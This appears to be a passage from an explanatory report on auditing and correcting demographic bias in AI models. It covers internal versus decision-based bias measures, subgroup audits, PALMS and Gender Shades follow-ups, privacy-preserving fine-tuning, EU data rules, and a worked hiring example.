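The GPT comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. The Claude comparison changes only a setting, and it shows that a score obtained without reasoning may be a poor guide to a product that uses reasoning. Reasoning did not similarly weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative overtones of the word "cause". Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning interacts with the training that teaches models to avoid stereotypes. If so, the associations may remain and could affect tasks where the stereotype is harder to recognise.

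A strong association doesn't necessarily lead to biased decisions. Abdullah X first had each model estimate the chance that a person with a given surname had attended a prestigious university or an elite type of school. Gemini 3.6 Flash's estimates were 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. But when it evaluated matched applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, the surname made almost no difference. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20 and not significant.

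The correlation is a weak basis for general conclusions. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which includes fairly strong relationships in both directions. Hardly any model showed an effect on decisions, so there was little for the associations to predict. The profiles also gave clear evidence on four relevant criteria. The Gemini result is more informative because it shows that a model can have strong stereotyped associations without applying them to its decisions when it has good evidence to use instead.

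### Measurements inside a model

Researchers have long hoped to detect bias directly in a model's internal representations, without building a test for every use. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes where a bias is located from how openly the model expresses it. Asking a model to pair names with words tests for bias indirectly but still measures outputs. An internal measure uses the numbers the model uses to represent words or concepts.

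The classic example is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Older language systems represented each word as a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. For a word w, WEAT calculates

average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

and compares the results for, say, career words and family words. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked whether this predicts bias in use. They made embeddings more or less biased, then used them to train systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech, in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, they found a fairly high correlation in a handful of conditions and none, or a negative one, in most.

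Later work suggests that mismatched tests explain part of this failure. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tests of the finished systems. The correlation was moderate to high for pronouns, but still close to zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy, on the pronoun test. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that results depend on the test data. An internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in use no longer correlated at all when the researchers calculated it on a different dataset.

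The high correlations in *Bias after Prompting* also depend on using the same measure and the same sentences before and after prompting. Besides gender, the paper found correlations of at least 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Its "intrinsic" measure was the probability the model gave to possible answers, which is much closer to the model's final behaviour than the geometry of word embeddings is. The size of the bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 8B, average gender bias fell from 37% to 26% after prompting with examples, while the pattern across occupations barely changed. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) measures bias in internal representations instead, and on two Gemma 2 models the results correlated positively with every behavioural measure tested. By contrast, the CLIP transfer study described earlier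 found no significant relationship between bias in the image model and bias in the finished system.

Changing a model's internal bias and then measuring its decisions tests the link between the two more directly than calculating correlations. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give more equal probabilities to "women" and "men" in answer to questions such as who has difficulty repaying loans, then used the models to make predictions about credit, employment and income. Fairness improved in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy. Karvonen and Marks intervened while the model was running. They identified the directions in its internal activity that distinguish race and gender, and moved the model's activity for each applicant to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced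 the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every realistic test.

These experiments are good evidence that internal bias can contribute to biased decisions. An employer cannot use them to convert an internal score into an expected gap in interview rates. An internal measurement can suggest what to test, but the employer still has to test the decisions.

### Checking every subgroup

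An audit that finds no gap between men and women, or between Black and white applicants, can still miss a severe bias. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the example of a model that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, the model accepts half the applicants of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women. They call this pattern *fairness gerrymandering*, and it also occurs outside invented examples. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common correction methods often satisfied a fairness rule for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

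Checking every combination of attributes can miss large gaps because it splits the applicants into many small groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so if an employer's 100,000 past applications were spread evenly among them, each group would have about 98 people. If the overall acceptance rate were 50%, the employer could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more from that rate after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 tests.

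Kearns and colleagues make the statistical problem easier by giving small groups less weight. If α is a group's share of the population and β is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, they call a model fair when

α × β ≤ γ

for every group in a chosen collection, where γ is a small tolerance. This has a cost. A group that makes up 1% of applicants and has an acceptance rate 40 points below average scores 0.004, which is less than the 0.005 for half of the applicants with a 1-point gap. An employer concerned about small minorities would have to set γ very low, which requires more data.

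Under this definition, a moderately large sample is enough to estimate every group's gap, but finding the worst group among so many may take too much computing time. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels better than chance whenever a given collection contains one, even if no rule predicts them perfectly. In an audit, the labels are the model's own decisions, and the rules may use only the sensitive attributes.

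Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants but only 30% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. It then accepts 55% of the rest. Someone who guesses "rejected" for members of the group and "accepted" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Conversely, if a rule based on sensitive attributes predicts the decisions better than chance, it picks out a group that the model treats differently. Learning theorists had already shown that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case even for simple kinds of rules, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Auditing for groups defined by such rules is therefore also intractable in the worst case.

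The worst case may be rare, and ordinary machine learning often succeeds at problems that are intractable in theory. An employer can train a simple classifier to predict the screening model's decisions from sensitive attributes alone. If the classifier does better than chance, its rule describes a group to investigate. Kearns and colleagues did this with linear regression on data about crime in American communities, searching groups defined by 18 attributes.

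The employer should then measure the gap again on applications that the search didn't use. With enough freedom to define groups, a search will always find one that looks badly treated, such as the people the model happened to be wrong about. A gap that persists in new data is real, however the employer found it. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that no gap exists, because the classifier may have missed a group or the employer may never have recorded the attribute that defines it. The employer should name in advance the subgroups it most wants to protect and collect enough applications to test each one directly.

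## How an audit result informs the decision to fine-tune

When an audit finds a gap between groups, the employer still has to find out whether it can change the model, whether it has the right data and whether it could recognise a successful correction.

### Questions to answer before fine-tuning

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the gap reappear in new data and new training runs? | Gather more evidence, or switch to a less biased run or base model |
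| Is the gap large enough to matter? | Leave the model alone and keep measuring |
| Can the employer change the weights? | Change the cut-off or the prompt, or use another model |
| Are there group labels and enough counterexamples? | Collect or create them |
| Can the employer measure success on data it has not trained on? | Set test data aside or collect more, and do not deploy the model until then |

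A gap can depend on the training run as well as on the sample of applicants. Savani and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three datasets with ten random seeds, which determine the weights that training starts from. The standard deviation of the bias was about ten times that of the accuracy. An employer that can repeat the training, or choose between several base models, may therefore find a version that is just as accurate and much less biased. It should then measure that version's bias again on new applications, because the least biased of ten models probably got its good result partly by chance.

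Researchers use different limits for how large a gap has to be to matter. Savani and colleagues aimed for a bias below 0.05, or 5 percentage points. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) treats a difference above 0.1 or a ratio below 0.9 as a common sign of bias. Those two rules can give different results. If a model picks 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only 0.01 but the ratio is 0.5.

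Limits like these help an employer decide whether a gap deserves attention and whether a correction has gone far enough, but they don't show whether fine-tuning can reduce the gap that far. No published protocol appears to set a numerical threshold for feasibility. A single number would be hard to justify, since Wang and Russakovsky's network needed eight times as many photographs to lose one inherited bias as another.

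An employer that rents a model and can't change its weights can still adjust the model's decisions. Reject option classification, one of the methods Savani and colleagues tested, reverses decisions for members of the protected group whose scores are close to the cut-off. This takes little computing time. But the software needs data on each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and American law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. Changing the prompt avoids these problems, although the Apple researchers mentioned earlier found prompts unreliable for reducing bias.

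In Savani and colleagues' experiments, methods that changed the model's weights did better overall than methods that adjusted its decisions. Even a crude weight-changing method worked well on tables of personal records. It multiplied each weight by a random number close to 1, repeated this many times and kept the most accurate version whose bias stayed under 0.05. On photographs of faces, a more elaborate method that trained a second network to estimate the bias tended to work better. The comparison somewhat favoured the weight-changing methods, because they optimised the same score the researchers used to compare results and the other methods did not.

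The experiments also show why an employer needs separate test data. The tables had about 10,000 to 48,000 rows, yet the researchers found it hard to keep the bias under 0.05 on the test rows, and they thought this was because they had too few rows. An employer that used every labelled case for fine-tuning could meet its fairness limit on those cases and never learn that the model exceeded it on new applicants.

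### PALMS

A clear early example of an audit guiding fine-tuning comes from OpenAI. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) aimed to make GPT-3's answers on sensitive topics less harmful. They chose eight categories, such as injustice and inequality, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each.

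"Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets" describes a fine-tuning dataset that started with 70 questions on broad subjects such as history and government policy, with answers written to a common standard. After evaluating the model, the researchers added ten questions in the categories where it had done badly, bringing the total to only 80. One was "What makes a person beautiful?", with an answer explaining that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations.

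Solaiman and Dennison tested the fine-tuned models on 40 other questions, five per category, and compared them with the original models and with control models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Each model answered every question three times. Software scored the answers for toxicity. Because such software has biases, including a tendency to flag African American English, three people also rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched the intended position. The raters did not know which model had written each answer.

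The models fine-tuned on the 80 examples had lower toxicity and higher ratings than the others. They had not simply memorised good answers, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match in the training set. The researchers repeated the experiment on eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest models improved most. They suggest that larger models should need fewer examples for the same change in behaviour. They also speculate that the fine-tuned models extrapolate from text in GPT-3's pre-training data that already reflects the desired behaviour. On most tests of general ability, the largest fine-tuned model scored within 1% of the original.

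The control passages also reduced toxicity, though by less. Nobody had chosen them to correct a particular fault, so part of the improvement did not depend on a diagnosis. The dataset based on the diagnosis reduced toxicity more with fewer texts. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because that dataset used the same question-and-answer format as the test and the control passages did not. The main results also do not separate the effect of the ten added questions from that of the original 70.

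We cannot conclude that 80 examples are enough to correct a bias. Solaiman and Dennison began with 70 because results in earlier trials on the largest model had levelled off at around 60. In those trials they had checked the model's punctuation, the length of its answers and whether it answered the question, none of which measures bias.

Retesting the models also revealed new biases. Solaiman and Dennison had each model complete sentences about different groups 800 times and looked at the most common descriptive words. For Muslims, the largest model's top word changed from "Brotherhood", which they read as a reference to Islamism, to "Heterosexual". For Jewish people, "Intelligence", which is also a stereotype, replaced derogatory words. Some of the smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism. The researchers completed only one round of improvement, so nobody knows whether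 more examples would have removed these biases or replaced them with others.

An employer could copy the PALMS procedure for a screening model, but it would need to measure success by counting the model's decisions. PALMS changed the opinions in a model's answers, and raters judged those opinions against positions the researchers had written from an American perspective.

### What companies did after Gender Shades

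The companies that sell a model can correct a bias that outside auditors found without access to the weights. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

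Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three products and added two from companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They report that all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. Their overall error rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%, so a customer who looked only at the overall figure would have missed most of the problem.

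The contrast suggests that naming a company leads it to act, but does not prove it. The first audit did not cover Amazon and Kairos, whose products might have been worse to begin with or might have been improving too. The first audit also gave the named companies both information and bad publicity, and the comparison cannot show which led them to act, since a company may know about a bias for years and correct it only when customers find out.

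The follow-up is weak evidence about fine-tuning. Raji and Buolamwini tested the products from outside, so they couldn't tell from a lower error rate whether the engineers had fine-tuned the old model, trained a new one, or collected more photographs and started again. The results show that a company can greatly reduce a well-diagnosed bias within months, but not that fine-tuning achieved this. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors had used, so testing for a general improvement would require different ones.

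### When the developer cannot see the sensitive attribute

Corrections that use group labels assume that the engineers can access those labels. In a bank or hospital, privacy rules may keep data on ethnicity or gender with a compliance department, while the developers have only the task data. Kamalaruban and colleagues designed a way for the two sides to fine-tune a model together without exchanging records.

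Both sides start from the same frozen model. The compliance officer has pictures labelled by gender, and the developer has other pictures labelled for the task. Each side trains an adapter, which is a small set of low-rank corrections BA of the kind used in LoRA. The officer trains one to predict gender and sends it to the developer, but keeps the pictures, the labels and the final layer that turns the model's features into a prediction. The developer then trains an adapter for the task by minimising

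task loss + λ Σ (‖A_taskᵀ A_gender‖² + ‖B_taskᵀ B_gender‖²)

The sum runs over the adapted layers. Each squared term is zero when the two adapters work in unrelated directions, so the penalty discourages the task adapter from reusing the directions that identify gender. This formula follows the paper's description of its "orthogonality loss" in words. The paper's printed formula also subtracts an identity matrix inside each term. The subtraction is probably a misprint, because it would pull the adapters together.

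The researchers compared this method with two others. In "unlearning", the developer subtracts the gender adapter from the model before training it for the task. In adversarial training, the officer and the developer take turns. The officer adjusts one adapter to make gender harder to predict, and the developer adjusts the other to improve performance on the task. The tests used an image model with 86 million weights and two face datasets, CelebA and UTK-Face. Each figure is an average over three runs.

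| Task and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Unlearning | Adversarial training | Orthogonality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldness: gap in true-positive rate | 0.433 | 0.429 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Baldness: demographic parity difference | 0.086 | 0.084 | 0.128 | 0.085 |
| Baldness: share of "bald" answers that were right | 0.575 | 0.569 | 0.304 | 0.605 |
| Age over 40: demographic parity difference | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.181 | 0.207 |
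| Age over 40: accuracy | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.899 |

With the orthogonality loss, the model recognised bald women about as reliably as bald men, and it became slightly more accurate. Adversarial training closed the same gap, but about 70% of the resulting model's "bald" predictions were wrong.

Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that such methods can "effectively eliminate bias" where it is significant. Their results support this for the true-positive gap in one task. The orthogonality loss hardly changed demographic parity, even for age, where the difference was about twice their own warning level of 0.1. Some of that difference may reflect real ages, if the men in the collection are older, but the method would not help an employer who wanted equal selection rates.

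The baldness result also depends on very few people. The reported rates imply that the ordinary model called only about 0.03% of women bald, or at most about ten people in a test set of some 30,000 pictures. The baseline gap of 0.433 had a standard deviation of 0.181 across the three runs.

Checking the result would be difficult in practice. Calculating a true-positive gap requires both the right answer and the gender for each person. The researchers had both because their public datasets included them. The method is designed for situations where the developer has the answers for one set of people and the officer has the genders of another. They could train the model together, but they couldn't tell whether it had become fairer unless a third party held a test set with both labels.

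Other proposals deal only with measuring bias. In *P2NIA* (2025), the company that runs the model gives an auditor either an altered copy of its records or artificial ones that reproduce the model's behaviour. The company protects this data with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one person's record. The auditor calculates the bias from it without querying the model, and so has to trust the company to have prepared the data honestly. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), several auditors each question a language model with their own sensitive cases and exchange only summary statistics. Together they can cover more kinds of people than any one could alone. They also keep a history of one another's figures, which helps them notice false ones.

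### What EU law allows

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to the notes in an annotated copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, these include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act already had an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced it with a wider exception, Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both providers and users of other AI systems and models.

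The exception applies only when processing the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The organisation has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It has to secure the records, limit their reuse, document its reasons and keep other parties from accessing them. It also has to delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

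Under these conditions, an employer planning a correction should first consider paired applications with invented identities, because these may reveal a bias without using anyone's real ethnicity. It can't rely on the exception to send ethnic records to an outside auditor. Joint fine-tuning keeps the records where they are, but Article 4a contains nothing about adapters, so it is unclear whether sending one trained on such records would count as giving another party access. The employer should finish re-testing before it declares the bias corrected, because it must then delete the labels it would need to test again.

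Article 4a already applies, but the duty to check high-risk systems such as hiring tools for bias starts on 2 December 2027. A separate package of changes to data protection law is still under negotiation. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A month later, Duball still described the package as a set of proposals in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

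### A worked decision

Suppose a firm uses a screening model to choose applicants for interview (the figures here are invented). Over the past year the model selected 4,750 of 9,500 applicants from group A, or 50%, and 1,100 of 2,500 from group B, or 44%. The firm has the model's weights and may lawfully record which group each applicant belongs to. It also has 3,000 older applications that reviewers labelled suitable or unsuitable. Only 100 came from group B, and reviewers labelled only 40 of those suitable.

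The gap is unlikely to be chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 8 points and it appears in both halves of the year. The firm then takes 2,000 applications and changes only the details that signal the applicant's group. The two versions get different decisions in 120 cases, 80 against group B and 40 in its favour, which is a net gap of 2 points. Signals of group membership therefore seem to explain about a third of the original gap. The rest could come from differences in wording, qualifications or both.

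Whether a 6-point gap is too large depends on which limit the firm adopts. The difference of 0.06 is above Savani and colleagues' limit of 0.05 but below Kamalaruban and colleagues' limit of 0.1. The ratio of 0.88 falls short of the 0.9 that Kamalaruban and colleagues require, but it passes the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which flags only ratios below 0.8. A firm that chose its limit after seeing the result could therefore justify either answer. This firm had decided before the audit to act on any gap above 3 points. At equal rates, the model would have selected another 150 people from group B.

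Because the firm has the weights, it can try the simplest remedy first and repeat the original training with five new random seeds. The five models are about equally accurate, but their gaps range from 4 to 7 points. All are above the 3-point limit, so switching to another run would not be enough.

The obstacle is that the firm has too little labelled data. The model selects 75% of the suitable applicants from group A but only 65% (26 of 40) of those from group B. The 14 it rejected are the firm's most useful counterexamples. Fine-tuning on a similar number of examples achieved a lot with some of the small datasets described earlier, so it might work here, but the firm couldn't tell whether it had. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from about 50% to 80%. If the firm set aside half of them for testing, each person would change the result by 5 percentage points.

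The firm decides not to fine-tune yet. In the meantime, a recruiter reads every application that scores just below the cut-off, regardless of the applicant's group. Reviewers also label a random sample of 1,000 of last year's 2,500 applications from group B, without seeing the model's decisions or, as far as possible, any sign of the applicant's group. The sample must include people the model rejected, because otherwise the reviewers could not find the suitable applicants it missed.

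If 40% are suitable again, the firm gains 400 suitable applicants and has 440 in total. It reserves 225 for testing, which gives it about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap when it compares them with 725 suitable applicants from group A. It uses 50 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and trains on the remaining 165. The current model probably rejects about 58 of those 165, so the firm now has four times as many counterexamples for training and can still test the result. It adds unsuitable applicants from group B and both kinds from group A, so that the model can't simply learn to accept everyone in group B.

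After fine-tuning, the firm repeats the whole audit on applications it did not train on, using the prompt and cut-off it uses in practice. It measures the selection rates, the paired gap and the gap among suitable applicants. It also measures differences by gender, age, disability and dialect, and checks the combinations it named in advance, such as older applicants from group B.

Suppose the selection gap falls from 6 points to 2, which meets the firm's limit, and the gap among suitable applicants falls from 10 points to 3. The confidence interval for the gap among suitable applicants runs from about −4 to 10 points, so that gap has probably narrowed but could still be large. The gap between applicants under and over 50, which the firm had not targeted, has grown from 1 point to 5. With about 3,000 applicants over 50, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

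The firm keeps the old model in use, with the extra human review, instead of deploying the new one. It adds suitable applicants over 50 to the training set and fine-tunes again. It labels a new sample for the final check because it has already used the old test set's results to decide what to train on. If the model still fails on age, the firm can try another base model or stop using software for this decision.
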